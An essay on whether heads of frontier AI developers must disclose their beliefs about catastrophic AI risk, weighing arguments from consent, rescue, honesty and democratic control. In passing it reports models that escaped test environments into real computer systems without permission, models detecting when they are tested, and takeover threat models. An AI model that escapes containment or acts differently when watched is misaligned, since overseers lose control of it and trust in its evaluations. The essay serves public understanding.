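# Ethical and Legal Duties of AI Executives to Disclose Their Beliefs about Catastrophic Risk

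## What a duty to disclose a belief would require

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of the people who run these frontier developers think their technology carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of mass death or comparable harm, up to human extinction. Whether they are right is a separate question from whether they have a moral or legal duty to disclose this belief. They might owe disclosure to the public, customers, shareholders or officials, or to nobody.

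The question reached a mass audience in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a language model), resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He said both were "gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, not fake, because researchers who see the danger carry on, expecting a competitor to move faster if they stop. In another post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private.

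Within a day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research into making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He wrote that people there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he thought the chance of this happening in the next ten years was above 10%. In his view, Anthropic was making a real effort, but it had no plan so far for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Coxon's post had drawn over 110 million views by September 9.

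### What chief executives have said on the record

Neither Coxon nor Hubinger was running a company, but the people who do had been talking about extinction for years. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bloomberg Law's *AI Leaders Warn of ‘Risk of Extinction’ From the Technology* (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has compiled what company leaders say about extreme risks, lists two co-founders of xAI among the signatories, but not Musk, and nobody from Meta. Signing committed a person to very little about likelihood, since someone could sign in good conscience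 whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand or one in two.

Amodei and Musk have given numerical estimates most freely. In July 2023, Amodei guessed that things would go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would not (Fortune, 2023). By June 2025, his range on the record was 10% to 25% (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). That September, an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", industry slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei replied that he hated the term and gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025), which is not quite the same event as AI destroying humanity.

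Musk told US senators in September 2023 that the chance of AI killing everyone was "above zero". At a 2024 summit in Saudi Arabia, he said there was a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad". The Future of Life Institute's collection includes both remarks. In July 2026, he gave the same range for extinction and predicted that humans would lose control to AI within ten years, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Believes Humans Will Lose Control In A Decade*.

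Hassabis said in October 2023 that the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change, and in 2025 that the technology could be "terribly destructive", but the institute's collection has no percentage from him. His colleague Lila Ibrahim described the odds as "not zero" in August 2026, in Fortune's *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (2026).

Altman's record is the hardest to interpret. In 2015 he said AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". In 2023 he spoke of "lights out for all of us", and in 2025 he wrote that living through the arrival of superhuman AI would feel "impressive but manageable". On July 30, 2026, a reporter on Capitol Hill asked him for a percentage. He said the odds of AI wiping out humanity were "very low" but would not give even a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number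 on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). Six weeks later, while Coxon's post was circulating widely, he told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that no gamble with humanity is acceptable. On September 14 he wrote that AI progress "could go very badly" if humans lose control of AI or if one person, company or country gains enormous power from it, as reported by Scribner (2026) in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*.

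### Whether they believe something worse in private

Anthropic and OpenAI have spoken publicly about catastrophic risk, and Axios reported that some critics accuse them of exaggerating it to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favor incumbents.

There is little evidence that executives privately believe the risk is worse than they say publicly. The main evidence is Coxon's post about private fears. He was a first-hand witness at two frontier developers, and he gave up equity to speak. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. But the post identifies no executive and contains no private remark to compare with a public one. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

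Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems, both backed Coxon. They confirmed that people inside the labs think AI could kill everyone, but neither said that their bosses tell the press something different. Marks came closest when he said that concern generally rises with seniority. This is one employee's generalisation, but if it is true, executives would be among the most worried people at their companies. Axios's reporters wrote that they had spoken with dozens of people inside the two companies over several months and found them "increasingly spooked", but again did not name them.

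Amodei has gone further than any of them, at least in the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (September 13, 2026), which quotes him as saying "For too long the industry lied" about AI risks. No one is named in the headline, so it could refer to a rival's flat denials or to years of vague reassurance from the whole industry. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, reports that Amodei told CNN the same day that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, which would be an odd thing for a chief executive to say if he were hiding his fears.

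Altman's move from "very low" to "very badly" might reveal a private view under pressure, or it might not be a change at all, since the first phrase describes how likely the outcome is and the second how bad it would be, and a person can believe both at once. None of these accounts includes an email, memo or board minutes in which the head of a frontier developer gives a figure at odds with the public one. The case for a duty to disclose therefore has to rest on what such an executive would owe if their private and public estimates did differ, not on a proven cover-up.

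### Belief, evidence and hazard

Hubinger's reply contains two kinds of statement that a disclosure rule would have to treat differently. The 10% is his own degree of belief, while the lack of a plan is a fact about the company's work. An outsider with enough access could check that fact by asking for the plan and reading what the company provided.

Evidence is whatever moved a person towards the belief, such as experiments, trends or published arguments. Some of it is public and some is held inside the company. Coxon told Axios that models detecting that they are being tested is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A developer could release the logs that show this without anyone there stating a probability. An executive could also state an alarming probability on television and withhold the logs, and the audience would then learn how worried the executive is but not whether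 the worry is justified.

A known hazard is narrower than either. PBS reported that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed, within about a week of each other, that some of their models had escaped from tests and got into real computer systems without permission. Those incidents happened on particular machines at particular times. Most legal duties to disclose danger developed around facts like these, and much of the difficulty with AI executives comes from extending those duties to opinions about the future.

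### Silence, half-truth and lie

Suppose the chief executive of a frontier developer privately believes there is a 15% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years. That figure is within the ranges that Amodei and Musk have given publicly. The executive's public behavior is what matters.

An executive could say nothing about their beliefs, talking about products and leaving questions about extinction unanswered. This silence is wrong only if the executive has an affirmative duty to disclose, meaning a duty to volunteer information, which is distinct from a duty not to deceive.

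The executive might instead tell a half-truth, a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. "Our new model passed every safety test we gave it" could be accurate and still leave listeners thinking that the company sees no serious danger ahead. "The risk is not zero" would be similarly misleading from someone who thinks the risk is 15%. It would be candid from someone who thinks the risk is one in a million, and nothing suggests that Ibrahim privately holds a higher figure than her phrase implies. Coxon's complaint about couched phrasing is mostly about half-truths.

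The example executive might instead deny the risk by saying, "There is no realistic prospect of AI causing a catastrophe." That would be a lie, because the executive believes the statement is false and wants the audience to believe it. The same statement would not be a lie from Yann LeCun, who called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence "complete B.S." in 2024, while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, and by every sign meant it. A transcript alone therefore can't show whether the speaker lied. Under a duty to disclose his beliefs, LeCun would only report his confidence that AI poses no such threat.

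What must be disclosed also depends on the audience, because each audience makes different decisions. Members of the public vote and campaign. Users decide whether to rely on a product. Investors decide whether to buy shares, usually after receiving a prospectus like the one Anthropic needed for its stock-market listing, which was then weeks away. Regulators decide what to inspect or forbid, and legislators, some of whom reacted to Coxon within days, decide what regulators may do. The board can change the company's course or replace its chief executive. A fact is material if a reasonable person in the audience would weigh it in deciding, so the same 15% may be material to a director choosing between two research plans and close to irrelevant to a customer choosing a spreadsheet tool. A board that has already heard the executive's estimate, even informally, cannot complain that it was withheld,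 though customers might.

A disclosure duty must also specify who owes it. Hubinger wrote "I personally think" about the 10% and "we" about the missing plan, and he was right to use the singular for a belief and the plural for a plan. Employees, not the company itself, hold beliefs about the probability of doom, and they disagree. If the chief executive says 15%, the chief scientist 2% and the head of safety 40%, the company has no single honest figure to publish, though it could publish the spread. Logs, incident reports and plans do belong to the company, and an executive who released them acting alone might breach a duty of confidence. A duty on the company therefore suits evidence and hazards, while a duty to reveal a belief has to fall on a person. That person may be speaking for the company at the time, in which case both are involved.

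### Why a probability is harder to regulate than a test result

If a developer reports that a model escaped its test environment in 3 runs out of 200, an inspector can read the logs or run the test again. An inspector cannot check the example executive's 15% estimate this way, and waiting helps very little. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of a catastrophe within ten years at 15%, an optimist puts it at 1%, and none occurs. The pessimist had given that outcome a probability of 0.85 and the optimist 0.99. The ratio is about 0.86, so an observer's trust should shift only slightly towards the optimist. A catastrophe would favour the pessimist by fifteen to one, but it might leave nobody alive to use that evidence. Observers also cannot rely on a track record, as they can with weather forecasters who have made thousands of forecasts, because nobody has one for predicting extinction.

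Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI can't sensibly be ranked against one another, because they cover different outcomes and periods. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Hubinger's figure is for AI killing all humans within a decade. Amodei's 25% is for things going really badly, with no date. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a November 2026 lecture by Paul Christiano, a researcher who had joined OpenAI's board that September. He told the audience there was "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year AI would leave them dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally.

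A true estimate can mislead simply because of the time horizon it covers. If the yearly risk is constant, a 15% chance over ten years is 1 − 0.85^(1/10), or about 1.6% a year. The example executive could therefore truthfully answer "under 2%" when asked about the coming year, which would reassure most listeners.

A probability also depends on what people do next. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like a roll of dice, because builders and governments can change the odds. In his lecture, Christiano likewise gave a conditional estimate, with roughly even odds of an AI takeover if developers build as fast and as easily as they can. An honest executive may thus hold several estimates, one for the company's present plan and others for cases where rivals slow down or regulators step in. A rule that required disclosure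 of a single probability would let the executive choose the most flattering assumptions.

Even a sincere, well-defined estimate would be hard for listeners to interpret. Axios observed that people inside a lab may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety say that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Published estimates run as high as 99.99%, from AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and LeCun calls any such estimate a wild guess. Paddo is right that Hubinger's 10% is a belief and not a measurement, but Hubinger works with models the public has not seen, so the belief deserves some weight.

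A worse problem is that a duty to disclose one's probability of catastrophe would apply only to people who have one. Altman told TMZ that anyone willing to put an exact number on doomsday must be better than he is at statistics or at predicting the future. That may be modesty and a defensible view, but under a disclosure rule it would also be the safest thing to say. A well-advised executive would never write a number down and would discourage colleagues from asking for one. Developers cannot avoid producing a test result as easily, because a regulator can order the test.

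Courts can still determine what people privately believed from their emails, their testimony and what they did with their own money. To show that the example executive's denial was a lie, an accuser would need to prove only that the executive did not believe it, not that the 15% estimate was correct. The silent executive is much harder to accuse, because the accuser must first show that the executive had a duty to disclose the estimate to anyone.

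## Moral arguments that executives must speak

There are four moral arguments for executives to disclose their beliefs about catastrophic risk, based on consent, rescue, honesty and democratic control. Most of the philosophy behind them predates frontier AI and concerns car drivers, polluting factories, liars and passers-by who see a child drowning in a pond. The arguments support different duties, and the argument from honesty may not require executives to volunteer anything.

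### Consent

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was about to release GPT-5, and notes how the cases differ. Nobody has a reliable probability for the AI risk, the possible gains and losses are both far larger, and Altman, unlike the driver, has asked almost none of the people whose lives are at stake, all eight billion of them, for permission. Häggström thinks all these differences oblige Altman to show more restraint than the driver. The point about stakes is less clear than he suggests, because five minutes is a trivial gain, and passengers on their way to an emergency room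 might accept the 1% risk.

Häggström's main concern is whether to take the risk at all, but one detail of his example matters for disclosure. The passengers can see the bridge, so the driver's question needs no explanation. The example executive is more like a driver whose passengers all face backwards, and who can get meaningful permission only by telling them what is ahead. The argument from consent then runs:

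1. People have a right, which other considerations can override, that others not put them at risk.
2. Anyone who overrides this right needs either their agreement or a justification that respects it.
3. People cannot accept a risk, resist it or judge its justification if they do not know about it.
4. The executive is putting people at what the executive believes is serious risk, and knows things about it that they do not.
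5. The executive therefore owes them that information.

The right in the first premise comes from Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), which also explains why it cannot be absolute. Driving through a town slightly raises everyone's chance of dying there, so a strict right against risk would forbid driving. Requiring everyone's actual consent fails for the same reason, because any resident could veto any driver, resulting in "a society of stalemates". Häggström accepts that this also applies to AI. Giving each person a veto would prohibit any project that affects many people, and anything weaker than a veto is not informed consent in the medical sense.

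So executives do not need the consent of every person on Earth, and Hansson looks for a more workable rule. He rejects the usual one in risk analysis, that total benefits must exceed total risks, because it allows a factory to endanger its neighbors for other people's profit. Requiring each risk to bring a greater benefit to the person who bears it would stop almost all technology. He therefore considers whole systems in which people trade risks. For example, two towns might each breathe the fumes from making the other's goods. Because such a system could leave a lower class with most of the danger and hardly any of the gain, he also requires it to be fair. Under his proposal, one person may expose another to danger only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" from which the other also gains.

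The case for disclosure still holds after this change. Under Hansson's rule, whoever imposes a risk must justify exposing a particular person to it, whom he calls "Ms. Smith", and it is hard to see how anyone could do that while hiding the size of the risk from her. Hansson does not draw this conclusion in that paper, but *Rights, risks, and residual obligations* (Hansson and Peterson 2001) includes communication among the duties of people who impose risks, along with compensating those affected, making improvements, seeking knowledge and having an appropriate attitude.

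The public also needs the information before the decision is made. Häggström notes that OpenAI, in its technical report on GPT-4, judged the model "probably not yet capable of" replicating and gathering resources on its own, but said the question needed further research. OpenAI published the report alongside the model, so the public learned of this doubt too late to object to the release.

The premise most open to attack is that the executive imposes the risk. If rivals would build the same systems anyway, a single company may add only a small part of the 15%. Hansson leaves open whether risking an outcome means making it more likely or merely contributing to its causes. But a company that adds even one percentage point imposes the same 1% risk as the taxi driver, and imposes it on everybody.

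### Rescue and expected deaths

A duty to rescue can bind people who did nothing to create the danger. Singer (1972) argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* that anyone who can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant ought to do so. In his example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning must wade in, even though it will muddy their clothes. (A stronger version of his principle requires any sacrifice short of something comparably important.) The argument that executives must speak adds two premises, that a warning from the head of a frontier developer could help prevent a catastrophe and that giving it would require no morally significant sacrifice.

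Warning people is less certain to work than wading into a pond. It only makes prevention somewhat more likely, so the argument needs some way to weigh probabilities. The usual way is to multiply the chance of a disaster by the number of people it would kill. For human extinction, with about 8 billion people alive:

- at 15%, 0.15 × 8 billion = 1.2 billion expected deaths
- at 0.1%, 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million expected deaths

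The example executive's 15% is the probability of a catastrophe, which might not cause extinction. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, the expected death toll would be 120 million.

Häggström does the same calculation for a one-in-a-million chance and gets 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He takes that figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. This worry is much weaker for a 0.1% chance, which is a thousand times larger and means that each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed. Hansson reports that proposed thresholds for concern about a risk of death are most often 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, and rarely above 1 in 10,000.

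Hansson has another objection to using expected deaths. They are a good guide to road safety because luck evens out over many accidents. If compulsory seat belts cut expected deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will survive each year. Extinction can happen only once, so luck has no chance to even out. If the probability of extinction is 0.1%, the expected number of deaths is 8 million, but the actual number would be either zero or 8 billion. The 8 million is a measure of how much is at stake, not a forecast.

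Even a small probability of catastrophe can therefore create a duty to warn. Suppose a warning would reduce the risk by a thousandth of its current size. That would save 8,000 expected lives if the risk is 0.1% and 1.2 million if it is 15%, and either benefit would far outweigh a week of embarrassing press. But if the warning instead increased the risk by a thousandth, perhaps by prompting a rival to hurry, the same number of expected lives would be lost. What the executive says matters a great deal, but this calculation doesn't settle what they should say.

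"There is a serious risk" would fairly describe either a 15% or a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, though the two might justify very different policies. Precise numbers can also mislead. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for continued AI development. If each new model carried a separate 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98^35, or about 49%. An executive could truthfully announce a 2% risk before every launch without ever disclosing the cumulative risk.

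Singer denied that other bystanders reduce anyone's duty, since a child still needs saving if ten people stand by and do nothing. He allowed that what others have already given affects how much more is needed. Other executives have already warned the public a good deal. Compton and Lachter (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*, reported that Altman and Amodei urged world leaders to cooperate on AI governance because the technology could outpace humanity's ability to control it. Another warning in the same words would add little unless it came with new evidence. A warning from an executive who had previously denied the danger would also add more, because a denial by one company weakens the warnings of the others.

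Whether warnings are as cheap as the argument assumes is a harder question, and executives may have respectable reasons for silence.

### Lies, half-truths and secrets

The philosopher Sissela Bok wrote books on both lying and secrecy. In her book on lying, she called deceit and violence "the two forms of deliberate assault on human beings" because both can make people act against their will (quoted in Lee, *Bok*). She told the journalist Bill Moyers that lying is a way of gaining power over people by manipulating them (*Sissela Bok*).

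The argument from honesty starts from the premise that trying to give people a false belief about a serious danger is wrong without a special justification. The example executive's flat denial and the half-truth about passed safety tests are both attempts to do this, so both are wrong without such a justification.

Some philosophers think a half-truth is less bad than a lie. *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* contrasts Seana Shiffrin's view that lying is distinctively wrong with Jennifer Saul's view that the distinction between lying and misleading has no moral significance. As Webber (2023) summarises Saul's reasoning, lying and misleading need not differ in intention or outcome, or even much in method. That seems right for the safety-test example, where either one would leave the audience with the same false belief, as the executive intended. Webber adds that the comparison may change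 in special settings, such as a courtroom where a witness has sworn to tell the whole truth. An executive under a similar oath could hardly defend a misleading answer by pointing out that each sentence was true.

Bok distinguishes silence from lying. Mahon, in *Secrets vs. Lies*, quotes her as saying, "Whereas every lie stands in need of justification, all secrets do not." One reason to treat them differently is that people who have heard nothing from a company know it and may ask someone else, while people who have heard a half-truth think they have their answer and may stop asking.

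Mahon thinks Bok is too lenient about secrets. He distinguishes keeping a secret, which means withholding something the speaker believes is relevant to the exchange, from mere reticence. An airline passenger who chats with a stranger without mentioning their own inoperable tumor is being reticent, but if they hide it from their children, they may be keeping a secret. Mahon argues that keeping a secret always needs some justification, because the secret-keeper would want to be told if the positions were reversed and so fails to treat the listener as an equal. Planning a surprise party is justification enough. On this view, an executive who believes the technology could kill people is being reticent if they talk only about spreadsheets at the launch of a spreadsheet tool. If a senator asks whether it could kill people and the executive talks about spreadsheets, the executive is keeping a secret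 and needs a reason for it.

Executives can also deceive by staying silent. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts deliberately withholding information as deception when it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion. Thomas Carson, whom Mahon discusses, says withholding information can be deception when there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide it. If a developer promised to publish every serious safety finding and then left one out, readers would reasonably infer there was nothing to report. Engineering codes partly determine whether executives have such a professional obligation.

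Honesty thus constrains executives who speak about risk and, on Mahon's view, also those who avoid a relevant question. It requires much less of an executive who gives no interviews and has promised nothing.

### Democratic control

Häggström gives up on individual informed consent but still thinks that AI companies need the collective consent of the population. That would take elections in which AI risk is a central issue, and voters who understand it. When he wrote in August 2025, he saw neither. His position suggests a further argument for disclosure. Voters and legislators should control decisions that endanger the whole population, but they cannot control a danger that insiders conceal from them. Insiders should therefore disclose what voters and legislators need to know.

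Bok made a similar point when she told Moyers that the basic moral principles societies need include a constraint on secrecy. Without it, she said, violence, deception and betrayal can continue undetected. She was thinking largely of governments, and of officials who had hidden arms deals from Congress. She thought such secrets usually come out, but can last "long enough to do a terrible amount of harm".

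Officials owe voters an account because voters gave them their power. Nobody elected the head of a frontier developer, so extending this duty to companies takes a further argument. A decision that could kill everyone is a public matter even when a private company makes it, and leaving the public out is harder to justify when the person deciding was never elected.

This argument does not always require publication. Legislators could examine sensitive evidence in a closed session, though voters would then struggle to judge whether their representatives had responded well. The argument also does not mean that legislators should rely on what executives tell them. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to that year's one-sentence statement on extinction, warned against people who want to profit from bringing fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters". A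 legislature that heard only the executive's 15% estimate would know to investigate, but it would still need the test logs, the safety plans and independent experts to interpret them.

### Does the duty cover the belief or the reasons for it?

One might object that the executive owes the public only reasons, since an unsupported 15% is a hunch. Häggström describes a case in which reasons were mostly enough. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them wrote an analysis, concluding that ignition was very unlikely but recommending further work. Another physicist could check their analysis without knowing how nervous they were. The example executive's 15% has no comparable calculation behind it.

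An executive should not wait for proof of a danger before speaking about it. Hansson argues that it would be neither rational nor morally defensible for decision-makers to ignore early signs of danger because they fall short of scientific proof. He imagines checking a revolver, finding it empty and saying he knows it is unloaded. If someone then pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he would still refuse. High stakes make it reasonable to act on doubts that people would otherwise ignore, which also gives executives a reason to disclose such doubts. An executive's estimate of the risk may also combine many observations that look harmless individually, in which case publishing the observations without the estimate would not convey the worry.

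The arguments from consent and democratic control are therefore mainly arguments for disclosing the reasons behind an executive's belief. The belief helps show how an informed insider weighs those reasons. Hansson warns that, for non-experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk, and a percentage alone gives them no information about that chance. The argument from honesty, however, concerns the belief itself, whether or not it has a good basis.

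### Warning while continuing to build

Executives can be honest about catastrophic risk and still wrong the people they endanger, like a taxi driver who tells passengers the odds of a crash and then speeds up. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* argued that industry leaders should shut down their data centers if they thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. Wilkins similarly criticized Christiano because he thought Christiano's seat on OpenAI's board undermined his warnings.

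Häggström considers why leaders who acknowledge the risk keep developing AI. They may think someone else would build the technology anyway, or that their own company should build it before a less trustworthy rival does. They may also be overconfident about controlling it, or be following commercial incentives. He accepts all of these as explanations but says they do not automatically excuse the leaders' conduct.

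These are objections to building AI, and they do not show that executives who build it should have kept quiet about the danger. People who know the odds can at least try to stop the development. However, communication is only one of the obligations that Hansson and Peterson describe. An executive who issues warnings but does nothing to reduce the danger has neglected another, the obligation to improve.

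An executive might sincerely believe that the risk of catastrophe is 15% if the company continues developing AI and 20% if it leaves development to its rivals. Continuing would then be consistent with warning about the risk. But this justification depends on comparing the two estimates, so the executive would need to disclose both and explain the difference. Otherwise the public could not tell whether the executive was participating reluctantly or using the argument as an excuse.

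### Warning people who cannot act

According to Wilkins, Christiano told a lecture audience that, for most of them, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". His listeners had no obvious way to act on this. A taxi passenger warned of a danger can refuse the ride, but a person warned of extinction risk cannot escape it and usually has no influence over a frontier developer. Knowing about the risk therefore does not amount to consenting to it. If a warning frightens people without giving them a way to reduce the danger, the rescue argument gives no reason to warn them. It instead supports warning people who can change the outcome, such as directors, regulators and legislators.

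But those officials answer to people who are individually powerless. Häggström cites polls suggesting that a silent majority in the West wants to slow the race to superintelligence, and he hopes it will pressure companies and politicians. It can do so only if its members know what they are objecting to. The argument from honesty applies even if they have no influence, just as a patient with an inoperable tumor still has a complaint against a doctor who says that all is well.

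## Reasons executives might rightly stay silent

An executive who keeps quiet about a 15% chance of catastrophe may be doing so only to protect the company's share price, or for reasons that a fair-minded listener would accept. One way to tell the difference is the publicity test, which a policy passes if the people following it could defend it openly. Immanuel Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it has to stay hidden. Bok later applied a version of the test to lies, asking whether reasonable people, including those lied to, would accept the liar's excuse.

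The test applies to the policy of secrecy, not to the secret. A bank can announce that it never reveals the combination to its vault, and customers will approve without learning it. But if a developer announced that it would deny serious dangers whenever denial seemed useful, nobody would believe its denials and the policy would stop working. A reason to stay silent therefore does not necessarily justify denial. Short of denial, an executive could say nothing, wait, tell only officials, or speak publicly but leave out dangerous details. A reason for one of these options often does not justify the others.

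### A guess that sounds like expert knowledge

When the head of a frontier developer puts the risk of catastrophe at 15%, it sounds like a measured failure rate, though it may be a hunch. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) worries about people repeating a warning like Coxon's, that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, as if it set a date for extinction. On this view, a credible forecast states its assumptions and which observations would change it.

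Well-placed experts have been badly wrong about extinction before. John von Neumann, who chaired a US Air Force committee on strategic missiles, reportedly called it "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it (Bostrom 2011, *Information Hazards*, footnote).

Some evidence suggests that warnings move the least informed listeners most. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why advanced AI threatens extinction. He then discussed it for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics educator who raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 attendees gave before and after. The median estimated chance of extinction or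 permanent disempowerment, assuming that nobody impeded AI companies, rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Of the 15 attendees who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Confidence among these 15 rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 among all 89. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

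These people had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, there was no comparison group, and the speaker co-wrote the study. The result could mean that newcomers had the most to learn, or that they were the least able to spot a weak argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is consistent with this result, since it found that AI experts became only slightly more concerned after reading articles about safety, but its finding was inconclusive.

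These are good reasons for an executive not to give a bare number, and perhaps to wait until there is time to explain it, but they don't justify hiding the worry. Any executive could publicly defend saying, "I won't give a percentage, because you would take it for a measurement, but I think the danger is serious." The same caution should apply to vague estimates. Altman's "very low" is also an estimate, but it is harder to check. If the executive in the example used that phrase, it would mislead listeners about the executive's real view more than "15%" would.

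### Beliefs that may be mistaken

A more radical objection is that the catastrophic beliefs are false, so voicing them misleads the public however carefully executives phrase them. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls AI extinction a story that the industry has imposed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop the sceptical view further in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were nothing like a separate species.

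Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though in their first tests AI agents could not yet do open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. But they think the speed at which people and organizations change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. They attribute to many AI chief executives a "technological determinism" in which superintelligence overcomes all such bottlenecks. They consider society's resilience the most neglected defense. On their view, an executive who announces a 15% chance of catastrophe may be spreading a poor theory of how technology changes the world, and encouraging people to focus on slowing model development when they should be preparing their institutions.

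Kapoor and colleagues do not conclude that executives should keep quiet, and their view would not excuse the example executive's silence. Someone who believes the risk is 15% can't justify hiding that belief by saying it is false. If taking the critics seriously lowers the executive's estimate to 5%, then 5% is the honest figure. Critics also need to know what executives believe to rebut it, especially since those beliefs influence what the companies build. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that constant talk of the end of the world has made things worse, yet he liked Coxon's thread because it showed what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking. An executive who mentions that informed people disagree has done most of what the sceptics could reasonably ask.

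If the fears are mistaken, voicing them might distract people from real harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and examines, called talk of existential risk "fearmongering" and asked for discussion of actual risks. Lennard (2026) made the same charge in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* after Coxon's post, pointing to data centers and military AI.

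Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments during 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The existential-risk headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where people who read the existential-risk headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the third experiment did not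 reproduce it.

Reading a few headlines in an online survey is very different from hearing a chief executive testify to a legislature. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the finding does not show whether talk of extinction diverts funding or regulators' attention. Officials have limited time, even if the public can worry about two things at once.

### Races and misuse

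Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is one example. A general idea can be dangerous even without details, since a capable team that learns a fission bomb is possible may work out the rest. Drawing attention to information that is already public can also help an adversary by showing which of the many ways to do harm experts fear. An executive who publicly described exactly how a model had nearly helped someone make a weapon could create all these hazards.

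Talk of AI's vast power might also speed up a race. A government that hears AI could end humanity may conclude that it must develop it before its rivals do. Yet Bostrom observes that a country with a comfortable military lead may gain nothing by rushing out new weapons, because its rivals soon copy them and both sides end up with more destructive arsenals. On September 11, 2026, three days after Coxon's post, a reporter asked President Trump about extinction. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), he replied that he had no such concerns and worried instead about what would happen "if we don't win AI". But the next day Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk all endorsed it. It is hard to say how much Coxon's warning caused either response.

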